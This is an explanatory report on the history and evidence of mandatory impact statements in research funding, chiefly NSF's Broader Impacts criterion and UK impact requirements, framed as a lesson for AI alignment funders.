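# Mandatory impact statements in science funding: their track record and what it predicts for alignment funders

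## What are impact statements, and why do funders require them?

An impact statement is the part of a grant application in which a researcher describes how the proposed work would benefit people outside academia. Public funders began requiring these statements in the 1990s. Since 1997, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, has judged proposals on their "Broader Impacts" as well as their scientific quality. The UK's research councils, the public bodies that fund individual projects at British universities, required a plan called Pathways to Impact until March 2020. British universities also submit impact case studies to a periodic national assessment called the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Each case study briefly describes a benefit that past research produced and gives evidence for it.

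All of these are impact requirements, which are rules that make researchers justify their work, or have it assessed, by its effects outside academia. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Some of its funders ask applicants for a theory of impact, an explicit account of the steps that would lead from the research to a desired outcome. Public funders have been asking for much the same thing for about thirty years.

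### How the money reaches researchers

A competitive grant pays for one project. At NSF, the applicant's institution submits a written proposal. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, checks it against the rules and sends it to outside experts in the field. The experts may write separate reviews, meet as a panel, or do both. The programme officer weighs their opinions alongside factors such as what NSF already funds and whether a risky idea deserves a chance. The officer then recommends an award or a rejection to a division director, who normally gives the final scientific approval. NSF warns applicants that a full set of "excellent" scores does not guarantee funding.

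At NSF, reviewers advise the staff who make the funding decisions, which is why the agency uses the term "merit review" rather than "peer review", according to Holbrook and Frodeman's *Peer review and the ex ante assessment of societal impacts* (2011). Other funders give reviewers more power. In the same comparison, the European Commission funded proposals in the order its reviewers ranked them until the budget ran out.

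Few people read an impact statement, and the number has recently fallen. In a staff memorandum, NSF (2025) cut the usual minimum number of reviews from three to two, citing a reduced workforce and a backlog after a 43-day government shutdown. An NSF employee may write one of the two if the agency cannot find enough outside reviewers, and programme officers may now recommend an award without a panel discussion.

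Block funding pays an institution rather than a project. The UK uses both kinds of funding, an arrangement that the British Academy's *Recurrent Research Funding Across United Kingdom* describes as the "dual support system". Research councils award project grants through peer-reviewed competition, while separate funding bodies pay universities a recurrent sum by formula. Research England distributes about £2 billion a year in this way. About £1.3 billion of that depends on the volume and quality of research as measured by the REF, according to *QR funding and the REF*, a guide from the councils' parent body, UK Research and Innovation. Universities can choose how to spend the money (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2021). The REF rewards them for benefits their research has already produced, whereas British grant applicants promised future benefits.

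### Judging before and judging after

Assessors can judge the impact of research ex ante, from a proposal before the work is done, or ex post, from evidence of what happened. Scholars have mostly studied ex post assessment, according to *Ex ante evaluation of societal impact in research*, but applicants filling in a grant form face the ex ante kind.

*An openness framework for ex ante evaluation of societal impact of research* describes a proposal as a promise whose credibility the evaluator has to judge. Lai Ma's view in LSE's *Works of fiction* (2020) is harsher. She argues that impact is a prediction at the application stage, so reviewers' judgements of it rest on guesses rather than evidence.

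The same complaint applies to scientific merit. A reviewer who says that an experiment will advance its field is also forecasting, and Holbrook and Frodeman recall that John Ziman called the practice a "higher form of nonsense" in 1983, well before impact criteria became common. They argue that nobody has shown reviewers to be worse at judging impact than at judging merit. Their evidence is thin, though, because they studied the agencies' procedures rather than the results of funded projects. In their survey, which drew 490 usable responses, people reported feeling only slightly less comfortable assessing the practical value of research than its intrinsic value, but comfort is a poor proxy for accuracy. Holbrook and Frodeman established only that both sides bear the burden of proof.

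### Three jobs: select, steer, account

Funders have wanted impact requirements to help them select projects, steer researchers and account to the public for the money. One British reform shows all three aims. In 2006 the research councils' chief executives proposed that review panels include people expert in spotting work of potential economic importance, which would help to select projects. They also proposed that the councils influence how universities behave, which would steer researchers. Times Higher Education reported both proposals. A group under Peter Warry had meanwhile considered how the councils could account for their spending by demonstrating "a major increase in the economic impact" of it, as the government recalled in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Memorandum to update the Government Response* (2007). A requirement can achieve one of these aims and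 fail at the others, so each needs its own test.

| Job | Evidence of success | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Select: choose projects that will do more good | Projects that win because of their impact scores go on to produce more benefit than the projects they displaced | Reviewers ignore the statements, disagree about them at random, or pick projects that turn out no better |
| Steer: change what researchers study or do | Researchers under the rule choose different questions, partners or activities from comparable researchers outside it, and somebody gains | The same research continues under new wording, or researchers abandon valuable work whose benefits are hard to describe |
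| Account: show the public what its money buys | Accurate, checkable accounts reach the people who set budgets, at a reasonable cost | The accounts exaggerate, cover only hand-picked successes, or go unread |

Selection is the most demanding use of impact statements. It works only if reviewers read the statement and roughly agree about it, their view affects who gets funded, and their forecast is better than chance. Many systems may fail before the accuracy of the forecast matters. Oxley and Gulbrandsen (2025), in *Variability and negligence*, observed review panels and interviewed panellists at five funding organisations. The panels gave societal impact little weight and judged it inconsistently, except where impact had its own criterion with a clear weight and the panel scored it together in a highly structured discussion.

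Steering does not depend on forecasts in the same way. If writing a statement prompts a scientist to talk to a hospital or a ministry early, it may have been worthwhile even if no reviewer read it closely. But a count of meetings and outreach events is weak evidence that anybody benefited. British MPs complained that some of the research councils' own performance measures recorded activity rather than output and might themselves change what researchers did.

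Funders account for their spending partly for political reasons. Reed et al. note that evidence of impact helps agencies justify their budget requests to governments. This purpose is separate from informing people about what the research achieved, since a misleading account can protect a budget and an honest one can fail to impress a legislature. The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy, still wants such accounts. Its *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) calls for portfolios of awards that show taxpayers what they are getting. Impact statements alone cannot show this, because they record what applicants promised.

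### From the post-war bargain to performance management

After the Second World War, governments funded academic research but largely let scientists choose the problems. Other scientists judged the quality of the work, and the public trusted that benefits would follow. People often trace the rationale to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. *A Process Approach to Research Impact*, from the New Zealand research programme SfTI, credits him with introducing the "linear model", in which basic research produces knowledge that later work turns into useful things.

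Alan Waterman, NSF's first director, restated the bargain in *The Changing Environment of Science* (1965). He argued that even if usefulness was the main justification for basic research, practical results would be greatest when funders did not confine support to areas of foreseen practical importance. He also worried that, because free research has vague and uncertain prospects, its advocates might be tempted to "oversell it by extravagant claims" when budgets tightened.

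Budgets had been growing so fast that no one had to choose. US government spending on research and development, including space, rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Even so, NSF never funded on scientific quality alone. *Making Judgments About Grant Proposals* (Rothenberg, 2010), a history of NSF's review criteria, finds that the agency always received more worthy proposals than it could fund, and that politics and policy obliged it to consider more than good science.

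In the 1990s and 2000s, governments began to ask every public programme for results. *The Use of Societal Impacts Considerations in Grant Proposal Peer Review* (Holbrook 2010) lists the American milestones: the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, the White House budget office's 2002 rating tool, and a 2009 memorandum from the same office calling for evaluations of programmes' causal effects. In Britain, the Warry group's recommendations led every research council to publish annual impact reports, according to the UK government's *Economic impacts UK research council system*. The councils could already point out that Britain, with 1 per cent of the world's population, produced 9 per cent of its scientific publications, but Times Higher Education's *Research councils to give users more say* reported that they had concluded this was no longer enough.

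Holbrook found it odd that when legislators and budget officials asked to see the outcomes of research, agencies responded by changing how they reviewed proposals. A rule adopted for accountability became a tool for selection, with peer reviewers asked to consider societal benefit before the research was done, even though their expertise lay elsewhere.

### The original arguments

The physicist Weinberg (1964), then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a large US government laboratory, made a classic case for public justification in *Criteria for scientific choice*. Weinberg separated internal criteria (is the field ready for progress, and are its scientists competent?) from external ones, which ask why society should want the work. The external criteria were technological merit, social merit and scientific merit, by which Weinberg meant a field's value to neighbouring sciences. Weinberg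 thought experts could answer the internal questions but could not be trusted with the external ones alone, because on a panel of enthusiasts the "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant" were usually the same people. Weinberg also argued that society no more owed support to scientists than to artists or musicians, and warned that if scientists refused to choose, congressional committees and budget officials would choose for them.

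Weinberg, however, was comparing whole fields, and gave molecular biology top marks and high-energy physics poor ones. Funders that require impact statements ask individual applicants a question designed for national budgets. Weinberg's argument doesn't show that a reviewer can apply the same questions to a single three-year project, where much less is known about the consequences, and Weinberg admitted that social merit was hard to judge even for a field.

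Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the opposing case in *The Republic of Science* (1962): "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each fitting a piece wherever the latest move has made it possible. He argued that a central authority directing them would only destroy the initiative that makes the method work. He called the practical uses of discoveries "doubly unpredictable", because discoveries come by unpredictable steps and their uses are incidental to those steps.

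In a famous anecdote supporting this argument, a BBC programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell in January 1945 what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded within months. The anecdote is weaker evidence about forecasting than it looks, since physicists on the bomb project already knew the answer that January. It is much stronger as a point about 1905, when Einstein published the theory. He could not have written a truthful impact statement then, because a dozen or more further discoveries had to come first. Polanyi also set aside the large volume of work in industrial and government laboratories, so his argument covers academic science and largely doesn't apply to mission-driven research.

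Later critics also questioned scientists' expertise in judging the social good. Barry Bozeman and Craig Boardman, whom Holbrook and Frodeman quote, asked why a geneticist who studies grasses should be better qualified to judge it than the person who mows the grass. Others developed Polanyi's fear of distortion. *Rethinking Policy Impact*, a literature review by MacDonogh, Davies and Smith, collects warnings that impact rules push academics towards short-term policy questions, discourage criticism of government and invite fictionalised accounts of future benefits. It also cites interviews in which UK academics treated impact as one more thing to include in their work rather than a driving force.

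These objections apply to different uses of impact statements. If the benefits of research can't be foreseen, funders can't select proposals by their predicted benefits, but they can still account for past research. The objection that impact statements distort research applies to steering, and it assumes that steering works. If researchers meet the requirement with boilerplate, stock text that would fit many proposals equally well, it wastes their time without changing their research.

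### Why impact is hard to measure

Every test in the table is hard to apply because research can take so long to have an effect. Morris and colleagues (2011), cited by SfTI, estimate that health research takes about 17 years to produce benefits, and such lags are hard to measure even where the route from laboratory to use is clear. Most grants end long before then. An evaluator who reports after five years will catch quick, visible effects and miss the slow ones, which penalises basic research in particular.

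Attribution means establishing how far a given piece of research was responsible for a benefit. Waiting makes this harder, because over the years a project's contribution mixes with those of other projects, companies and governments. Alan Hughes and Ben Martin, whose work MacDonogh and colleagues review, argue that impact tends to grow with time but becomes harder to attribute. Credit is especially hard to divide when a policy rests on a synthesis of many studies, or when research slowly changes how officials think about a problem without a traceable effect on any one decision. Chance and political convenience can also produce an "impact" for which a researcher is rewarded.

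The hardest problem is establishing what would have happened anyway. Suppose a funded project leads to a vaccine that a rival laboratory would have found a year later. The grant made the vaccine available one year earlier, which may be a great benefit but is far less than the vaccine's full value. The same problem arises in judging the requirement itself. A chemist who visits schools under a Broader Impacts plan may have visited them before the plan existed, in which case the rule changed only the paperwork. To isolate the rule's effect, an evaluator needs a comparison group of similar researchers who did not face it, or a sharp change in the rule at a time when little else changed. Asking researchers whether the rule influenced them is easier, but it provides only their opinion.

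Funders have also failed to provide much of the evidence needed to test reviewers' predictions against results. Holbrook and Frodeman explained that they had not run such a test because agencies generally did not publish proposals and reviews, and tracked publications and patents far more closely than benefits to society.

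## What has the US National Science Foundation asked for since 1997?

NSF's Broader Impacts criterion has kept its name since October 1997, but Congress, the National Science Board and NSF's leaders have all changed what it covers or how applicants must address it. Studies of the criterion from different years may therefore have examined different rules.

### Four criteria become two

NSF considered broader impacts from at least the 1960s, according to its *Perspectives on Broader Impacts*, long before it made them a separate criterion. In 1981 the Board adopted four criteria for research proposals: the competence of the researchers, the intrinsic merit of the research, its "utility or relevance", and its effect on the infrastructure of science and engineering. Utility meant the chance that the work would serve a goal outside its own field, such as developing a new technology or solving a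 social problem. Infrastructure included education and the supply of trained scientists as well as laboratories and instruments.

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 gave NSF a reason to revisit its review criteria. The Act required federal agencies to write strategic plans, set annual performance goals and report whether they had met them. It placed no such duties on individual grant applicants, but NSF would find it hard to report progress towards public goals if its reviewers ignored those goals. A task force of Board members and NSF staff proposed a simpler set of criteria, which the Board approved in March 1997.

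The new criteria took the form of two questions, one about a proposal's intellectual merit and the other about its broader impacts. Under broader impacts, NSF listed five things for reviewers to consider:

- whether the project combined discovery with teaching, training and learning
- whether it broadened the participation of underrepresented groups, for example by gender, ethnicity, disability or region
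- whether it improved the infrastructure for research and education, such as facilities, instruments, networks and partnerships
- whether the researchers would disseminate the results broadly
- what benefits the activity might have for society

Only the last item was directly about what good the findings might do. A scientist could address the other four largely through ordinary university work such as training graduate students, sharing equipment and giving talks. NSF also told reviewers that not every item would apply to every proposal. One applicant could therefore offer a summer job for two undergraduates and another a possible route to a new antibiotic, and the panel had no common scale for comparing them.

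### How NSF enforced the rule

For the first five years, an applicant could neglect the second criterion with little risk. In July 2002, NSF notified the heads of universities and other grantee organisations that from 1 October it would return without review any proposal whose one-page summary did not address both criteria in separate statements. This was a serious penalty because an applicant who misses a competition may have to wait a year for the next one.

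NSF staff could quickly check whether a statement was there, but they left reviewers to judge its quality. NSF penalized applicants who left the statement out, but not those who later failed to do what they had promised. It also published examples of suitable activities, including mentoring school pupils and giving presentations at museums. These examples made the criterion easier to understand, and they also gave applicants something to copy.

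### Congress writes a list

Researchers complained for years that the criterion was irrelevant, impossible to answer or simply unclear, as Frodeman and Holbrook (2012) recalled in *Science: For Science's or Society's Sake?*. Congress answered the last complaint. In the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, it told NSF to apply a Broader Impacts criterion "to achieve" eight goals:

- greater economic competitiveness
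- a globally competitive workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM)
- greater participation in STEM by women and underrepresented minorities
- more partnerships between universities and industry
- better STEM teaching in schools
- better STEM teaching for undergraduates
- greater public scientific literacy
- greater national security

Through the Act, Congress also wanted researchers to use proven programmes for this work where they could, to be free to spend some grant money on evaluating their activities, and to show that their universities would support them.

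The Board had already set up a task force in February 2010 to review the criteria, according to *National Science Foundation's Merit Review Criteria*, a library entry from IGERT, an NSF graduate training programme. In June 2011 the task force published a draft that followed Congress closely. It listed nine national goals, the ninth being better infrastructure for research and education, and reviewers were to begin by asking "Which national goal (or goals) is (or are) addressed in this proposal?"

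Researchers had complained that the criterion was too vague, and they now objected that it was too specific. The goals in the Act included neither public health nor the environment, so an ecologist whose work might save a wetland would have had to present it as a contribution to competitiveness or teaching. The task force gave way, and its co-chair, John Bruer, told Nature's news blog that the list had "raised problems about why some things were on the list and others not".

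The final version, which the Board adopted in December 2011, defined Broader Impacts as a project's potential to benefit society and to help bring about "specific, desired societal outcomes". It had no list of outcomes, so applicants would choose their own.

Frodeman and Holbrook welcomed this. They argued that some vagueness gives applicants and reviewers the most freedom to answer the demand for accountability in their own way, and that Congress had required NSF to have the criterion but not to adopt the list. That is a generous reading, since the Act specified what the criterion was to achieve. But reviewers who are free to decide what counts as a benefit are likely to disagree about how much of it a proposal offers.

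When NSF put the new criteria into its proposal guide, it still listed outcomes that it valued, including most of the goals in the Act. It introduced the list with the words "include, but are not limited to".

### What changed for applicants in 2013

The revised rules took effect in January 2013. The largest change was that reviewers now had to put the same five questions to both criteria. They asked:

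1. What is the potential to advance knowledge (Intellectual Merit) or to benefit society (Broader Impacts)?
2. How far do the activities explore creative, original or potentially transformative concepts?
3. Is the plan well reasoned and well organised, and does it include a way to assess success?
4. How well qualified are the people or institution to carry it out?
5. Do they have adequate resources?

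Before this change, an applicant could treat Broader Impacts as a list of good intentions, but NSF now expected a plan strong enough to be judged by the same questions as the science. It also required researchers to report the results at the end of the grant and when they applied for another.

| Document | October 2002 to January 2013 | From January 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Project summary | Separate statements on the two criteria | Separate statements on the two criteria, with an overview |
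| Project description | Broader impacts discussed as part of the general narrative | A separate section on broader impacts |
| Results of earlier NSF grants | A summary that included any contribution to training scientists | Results described separately under each criterion |
| Final report | No separate assessment of broader impacts | A separate account and assessment of broader impacts |

In 2010, a chemist proposing to study how plastic breaks down in seawater could have written that the project would train two doctoral students, that she would give a talk at the local aquarium, and that regulators might find the results useful. A reviewer following the 1997 questions could have counted training, dissemination and benefit to society as addressed.

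In 2013 the same three sentences would have left most of the reviewer's questions unanswered. If she proposed a workshop for schoolteachers instead, she would need to explain why a workshop was a sensible way to improve teaching, who would run it, what it would cost, and how she would check whether teachers used the material. Or she could base her case on the research itself and explain how regulators would get the results and what they could do with them. NSF accepted either approach, and it still did not require her to show that the benefit would be large.

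In the principles it issued with the new criteria, the Board warned that evaluating a small activity of this kind in isolation was "not likely to be meaningful" and that assessment might work better at a more aggregated level. Yet the review questions called for a way to assess success from each applicant, and each grant holder had to report on it. A chemist with a few thousand dollars for a workshop can count the teachers who came but can't do much to measure whether their pupils learned more chemistry.

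One answer was to pool the work. Alan Leshner, a Board member who had served on the task force, suggested looking at broader impacts across a whole institution, especially where projects were small. Universities began to set up offices to help their researchers plan activities and find partners. NSF reported in *Perspectives on Broader Impacts* that a new national network of these offices had 160 members from 94 universities and other non-profit organisations by August 2014. The offices may have improved the activities, but specialists were also helping to write the statements, which makes a well-written statement weaker evidence of a researcher's own commitment.

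### One criterion for very different benefits

The examples in that NSF publication show how much the criterion had come to cover. They include a travelling exhibition about technologies that restore human abilities, a nine-week summer placement for students at the CERN physics laboratory in Geneva, a campaign to improve the image of manufacturing in Florida, and research on Hurricane Sandy that might improve storm forecasts. The benefit of the hurricane research comes from its findings, while the other benefits come from activities that NSF paid for in addition to research or instead of it.

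An evaluator would need different evidence for each kind of promise. The organisers of a summer placement can follow the students and compare them with similar students who didn't get a place. To judge the hurricane research, someone would have to find out years later whether forecasters used it and whether their warnings improved. A high Broader Impacts score could reflect either kind of promise, so the score alone can't show whether reviewers favoured useful research or well-organised outreach.

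### The national interest

The next push came from Republicans in the House of Representatives. In February 2016 the House passed a bill that would have required NSF to explain in writing how each grant served the national interest, but it did not become law. Congress instead endorsed the two existing criteria in a non-binding passage of the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act, which took effect in January 2017. It called both "appropriate for evaluating grant proposals", citing the Board's 2011 task force, and described reviews based on them as a way to ensure that NSF's activities were in the national interest.

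As the University of California (2026) has pointed out, federal law requires NSF to keep both its intellectual merit and broader impacts criteria and to judge grant proposals by them. NSF may add other criteria, but it can't abolish either of these two by rewriting its own guidance.

Congress also rewrote the goals. In 2010 it had told NSF to use the criterion "to achieve" them. Now it told NSF to use the criterion "to identify and demonstrate project support of" them, which is easier to do from a proposal. Economic competitiveness stayed first on the list. The health and welfare of the public, missing in 2010, came second, and national defence moved up from last to third. The participation of women and underrepresented groups moved down from third to last. The order had no legal force because Congress did not formally rank the goals, but it reflected the priorities of a different majority.

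### Diversity and competitiveness after 2025

NSF went much further on 18 April 2025, in a statement of its priorities under the second Trump administration. It kept both criteria but said that efforts to broaden participation, including those researchers undertook to satisfy the Broader Impacts criterion, "must aim to create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and should not favour some groups at the expense of others. Research whose impact was limited to groups defined by a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, no longer fitted NSF's priorities.

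NSF had invited applicants to broaden the participation of underrepresented groups since 1997, and Congress still listed this among the goals of the criterion. A chemist who promised in 2023 to recruit students from a particular minority group was following NSF's guidance, but by 2025 the same promise could count against the project. NSF also terminated awards it judged out of line with its priorities, including awards on diversity, equity and inclusion. In a letter to NSF, Tonko (2026) and more than thirty other members of Congress put the cuts in 2025 at over 1,300 grants worth more than $700 million, though that figure covers terminations of every kind.

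The Board was meanwhile finishing its own review, through a commission on merit review it had created in 2023. NSF (2024) asked the public whether its principles, criteria and review questions were clear, with particular interest in Broader Impacts. The commission's report came out on 17 December 2025 after several delays, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* by COSSA, an association of social science organisations.

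The Board recommended that NSF keep two criteria, refine both definitions and "pursue renaming" Broader Impacts as "Societal Benefits". *National Science Board Convenes* (2026), an account of a Board meeting by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reports that the new name was meant to be clearer. The Board had some reason to want clarity, since only about half of the NSF staff surveyed thought it was clear how to assess the criterion.

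Renaming "broader impacts" to "societal benefits" would reduce one ambiguity. "Broader impacts" can mean any effect beyond the research itself, including harmful ones, whereas "societal benefits" points to good effects on people outside science. The new name would not settle which benefits matter most. *Merit review for a new era at NSF* (2025), the National Science Board's announcement of the report, singles out economic competitiveness and national security.

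The Board also wanted NSF to align its agency-wide portfolio of awards with national priorities. This would shift some of the work of meeting the criterion from applicants to NSF. For example, NSF can defend including some pure mathematics in its portfolio even though a single project may have no foreseeable use.

The National Science Board had expected to spend the following year working with NSF's leaders to carry out its recommendations, but President Trump dismissed the Board in April 2026, before NSF had renamed the criterion.

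### "Without regard to practical application"

On 10 September 2026, Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, set out a different approach in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*. Investigator-driven funding, in which scientists choose their own questions, would aim at scientific progress "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives" (Stone, 2026).

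Nine months earlier, the Board had insisted that everything NSF funds must benefit the American people. Stone's sentence is closer to the post-war bargain that NSF's first director defended. Taken literally, that sentence would leave little room for a Broader Impacts section in such proposals, since outreach and training are the most obvious "ancillary objectives" of a research grant.

The sentence has a narrower effect in practice. Stone was describing the purpose of one class of funding, not announcing a change to the review criteria. The law protects those criteria in any case. The same statement covers NSF-directed funding, for which the agency will set goals in advance to match national missions and strategic technologies. Programmes to develop scientific talent will form a separate portfolio with its own goals, although NSF may coordinate them with research.

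If NSF carries this out, it will separate much of what it has grouped under Broader Impacts since 1997. Talent programmes would take on more of the training, and NSF would choose the practical goals for directed research. Applicants for investigator-driven grants would still have to address the criterion, but their reviewers might reasonably give it less weight. Whether they do will depend on programme officers' instructions.

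### The draft rulebook of 2026

Those instructions are also under revision. NSF had prepared a new edition of its grant rulebook for the 2026 fiscal year but deferred it after an executive order required the White House budget office to rewrite the government-wide rules on grants. In June 2026 NSF published a draft replacement, the Guidance on Financial Assistance. According to NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the draft is meant to use plainer language, separate policies from procedures more clearly, and make changes required by law and executive order, among other purposes.

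The draft caused alarm mainly because of who would approve awards. Tonko and colleagues noted in their letter that NSF's summary claimed "no significant changes are made" to the guide on merit review. But the University of California compared the draft with the existing rulebook and found that an "NSF leadership official" would now have to approve each funding recommendation. NSF had not defined who that was. The university feared this would add an extra policy screen, and asked NSF to confirm that the official could not substitute unpublished criteria for Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts.

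An official who rejects a project because it does not serve current priorities is judging its benefit to society. If the official does this outside the published criterion, applicants can't address the judgement and researchers can't study it.

NSF received more than 3,200 comments. Knott (2026) reported in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* that in late October NSF removed the provisions that anticipated the budget office's unfinished rule. FASEB (2026), a federation of biological and biomedical societies, said in its comments to NSF that the revised draft also reaffirms the established merit review process. Funding recommendations would go to a supervisory senior scientist from the programme's leadership, and NSF tied the term "national interest" in award abstracts to its statutory mission.

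These accounts suggest that the October version keeps Broader Impacts, under its old name, as one of two criteria. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that by early December the main remaining dispute was over limits on international collaboration. NSF (2026) planned to issue the final Guidance in early to mid fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Until it does, the 2024 rulebook and its supplements apply, and applicants must still write a separate section on broader impacts.

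## Did NSF reviewers use Broader Impacts, and did researchers deliver them?

NSF's reviewers and staff have mostly treated Broader Impacts as the less important of the two criteria. In the division whose files researchers have studied most closely, grant holders reported nearly as many kinds of activity as they had promised, but fewer than half of the kinds they had promised for underrepresented groups. Evidence on whether these activities benefited anyone is much weaker.

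NSF keeps full proposals, rejected proposals and reviews confidential, and publishes only a short abstract of each award. Nadkarni and Stasch (2013) noted in *How broad are our broader impacts?* that an abstract generally has three to five lines on broader impacts. Most people who have studied the criterion have had to work from those lines.

### What applicants promised

Roberts (2009), in *Realizing Societal Benefit from Academic Research*, read the public summaries of 294 three-year awards that NSF made between October 2006 and September 2008. The sample had 42 awards from each of six directorates (NSF's main branches by field) and 42 from its polar office. Roberts chose only summaries that used some form of the phrase "broader impacts", to capture the researchers who had given the criterion the most attention.

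Of these researchers, 89% proposed some benefit to science itself, usually by training students. Only 43% claimed that their findings could help solve a practical problem, inform policy or serve industry, and 37% planned to work with people outside academia or bring the results to them. Researchers who claimed a practical benefit were no more likely to plan contact with the people who might use the results, though Roberts had expected them to be. About 14% of the sample both claimed a practical benefit and planned such contact, slightly less than the 16% we would expect if the two were unrelated. In mathematics and the physical sciences, about a third of researchers claimed a practical use, and none of them planned to tell potential users about it.

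Roberts suspected that many of these claims justified research that scientists wanted to do anyway. Predicting a benefit is the easiest way to satisfy the criterion because it doesn't commit the researcher to doing anything. But some scientists may have played down the uses of their work. Fewer than one in five biologists claimed a practical benefit, although about half planned to reach people outside academia. Roberts suggested that they feared their proposals would sound like medical research, which a different agency funds.

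Roberts also compared the 43% with a 1986 survey in which 53% of NSF-funded researchers believed their work had practical implications, and inferred that the 1997 criterion had not made researchers discuss uses more often. The comparison is weak because the survey recorded what researchers believed, while the summaries contain only what they chose to write in a few lines.

Fields differed a good deal. About 70% of the summaries in engineering and in the social and economic sciences claimed a practical benefit. Kamenetzky (2013), in *Opportunities for impact*, compared 360 abstracts of funded projects in biology, engineering, and the mathematical and physical sciences, and also found cultural differences in what researchers in each field proposed. A panel of engineers may therefore see as ordinary a plan that a panel of mathematicians would find generous.

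Nadkarni and Stasch examined the abstracts of 296 research awards that NSF's Ecosystem Studies Program made between 2000 and 2009, and recorded which of the five kinds of activity in the 1997 criterion each abstract mentioned. Only 65% mentioned any. Undergraduates, graduate students and schoolchildren made up 78% of the intended audiences named. Natural resource managers made up 5% and policymakers 2%, though they are the people best placed to act on ecological research. Nadkarni and Stasch concluded that NSF was mostly rewarding things that scientists already did, such as training graduate students in the field.

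About half of the abstracts for awards that had expired by the end of 2009 mentioned a broader impact, compared with about 85% for awards still running. Scientists had either begun to plan more activities with broader impacts or learned to mention them.

*A Framework to Characterize Broader Impact Activities* (Graef, Foster and colleagues, 2026) coded award abstracts separately for whom a project would reach and how deeply it would involve them, which distinguishes a website from a workshop for farmers. It covered 105 awards that NSF and the US health and agriculture agencies made to one university's college of agricultural sciences from 2015 to 2019, and found that audiences and engagement varied by funder. This method describes promised activities better than a count of categories does, but it doesn't show whether researchers carried them out, and the sample comes from a single college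 with a long tradition of working with farmers.

### What the abstracts left out

Abstracts were a poor guide to how much applicants had promised. In *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology* (2015), Watts, George and Levey used their access to confidential NSF files to retrieve the full proposals for 280 of the 296 awards that Nadkarni and Stasch had studied. They looked for the same five kinds of activity.

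They applied fairly strict rules for what counted. Publishing in a journal did not count as dissemination, and including a colleague in the budget did not count as building a partnership. A promise to recruit from underrepresented groups counted only if the applicant had a plan to do it. Even so, 96.4% of the full proposals included at least one qualifying activity, compared with 66.4% of the abstracts. Nearly a quarter of the proposals covered all five categories, but only about 1% of the abstracts did.

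Most of the activities missing from the public abstracts were in the proposals, and the researchers had left them out when they drafted the abstracts. The abstracts were therefore not evidence that a third of these ecologists had ignored the criterion. Watts and colleagues thought this self-censorship reinforced the impression that scientists cared less about broader impacts than about the science.

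The proposals contained about two and a half times as many activities as the abstracts, but each category made up nearly the same share in both. Activities for underrepresented groups were the smallest category, at 12.3% of the total in the proposals and 11% in the abstracts. So Nadkarni and Stasch's finding about the balance between categories is more reliable than their count of researchers who said nothing. The same may be true of Roberts's results for other fields, though nobody has compared abstracts with proposals there.

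### Did reviewers use the criterion?

At first, many reviewers ignored the Broader Impacts criterion. The National Academy of Public Administration examined the reviews of 25 proposals in 2001 and found that only about a quarter of reviewers discussed broader impacts, according to Roberts. By 2005, NSF had sent back 325 proposals, or about 1%, under its 2002 rule. Applicants evidently learned to include something about broader impacts. J. Britt Holbrook, quoted by Roberts, warned in 2005 that even if every applicant and reviewer addressed the criterion, answers without substance would not answer its question.

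Committees of outside experts reported much the same problem. Every few years, one of these Committees of Visitors checks a sample of an NSF programme's files to see how staff and reviewers handled proposals. Thirteen programmes had such a review in 2005, and nine of the reports described problems with how people interpreted or applied Broader Impacts, according to *what scientists and engineers are saying*, a web essay that collects their comments.

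The committee for molecular and cellular biology wrote, "Criterion I always addressed; criterion II [Broader Impacts] not always addressed". In astronomy, some reviews did not mention the criterion, while other reviewers thought up broader impacts for applicants who had supplied none. The committee for electrical and communications systems found that virtually all reviews now addressed both criteria, but that panels weighted Broader Impacts inconsistently and some reviewers addressed it very briefly.

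Staff at the upper-atmosphere programme had chosen borderline proposals for their committee to review, because Broader Impacts, as the second criterion, ought to matter most in those cases. It visibly influenced a minority of the decisions. The committee reported this but did "not find fault" with it. The committee for deep-Earth research asked for more clarity about the criterion "but not more emphasis". Both committees were checking whether NSF followed its own rules, and some of their members evidently shared the reviewers' priorities.

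Some committees saw improvement. In 2006 the physics committee praised programme directors for teaching applicants and reviewers about the criterion, and said the results were clear. Committee reports are useful because committee members read confidential files, but the reports are impressions, and the committees did not count consistently.

Watts and colleagues drew a second sample from files prepared for Committees of Visitors, with 158 awarded and 158 declined proposals from all four programmes in environmental biology between 2000 and 2010. They scored each proposal from zero to five, counting each of the five categories once however many activities fell under it. The awarded proposals scored 534 in total and the declined ones 485.

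Awarded proposals averaged about 3.4 Broader Impacts categories and declined ones about 3.1, a difference of 10%. Watts and colleagues thought this reflected well on the review process. The same difference would also appear if reviewers had ignored Broader Impacts entirely and careful applicants had written both parts of their proposals well. Nadkarni and Stasch had raised this possibility before anyone had the data.

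Awarded proposals included nearly 17% fewer activities in the "benefits to society" category than declined proposals did, which fits even less well with the idea that reviewers rewarded broader impacts. This category is the closest to what most people would take "broader impacts" to mean, but Watts and colleagues suggested that reviewers may have discounted it because it is also the vaguest.

They also checked the panel summaries, in which panels record their reasons. Panels mentioned fewer activities than the proposals contained, and in most categories they mentioned about as many for declined proposals as for awarded ones. Summaries are short, and panels may discuss things they don't write down. Still, if broader impacts had often decided the outcome, we would expect panels to have recorded more of them for awarded proposals.

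### Pass or fail

Three years after the 2013 rule change, Verdín interviewed four programme officers during a summer internship in NSF's engineering education division (*Quantifying and Assessing Trends on the National Science Foundation's Broader Impact Criterion*, 2017). One said that reviewers tended to treat Broader Impacts as "a pass or fail", and that panels then used Intellectual Merit to distinguish between the proposals that passed.

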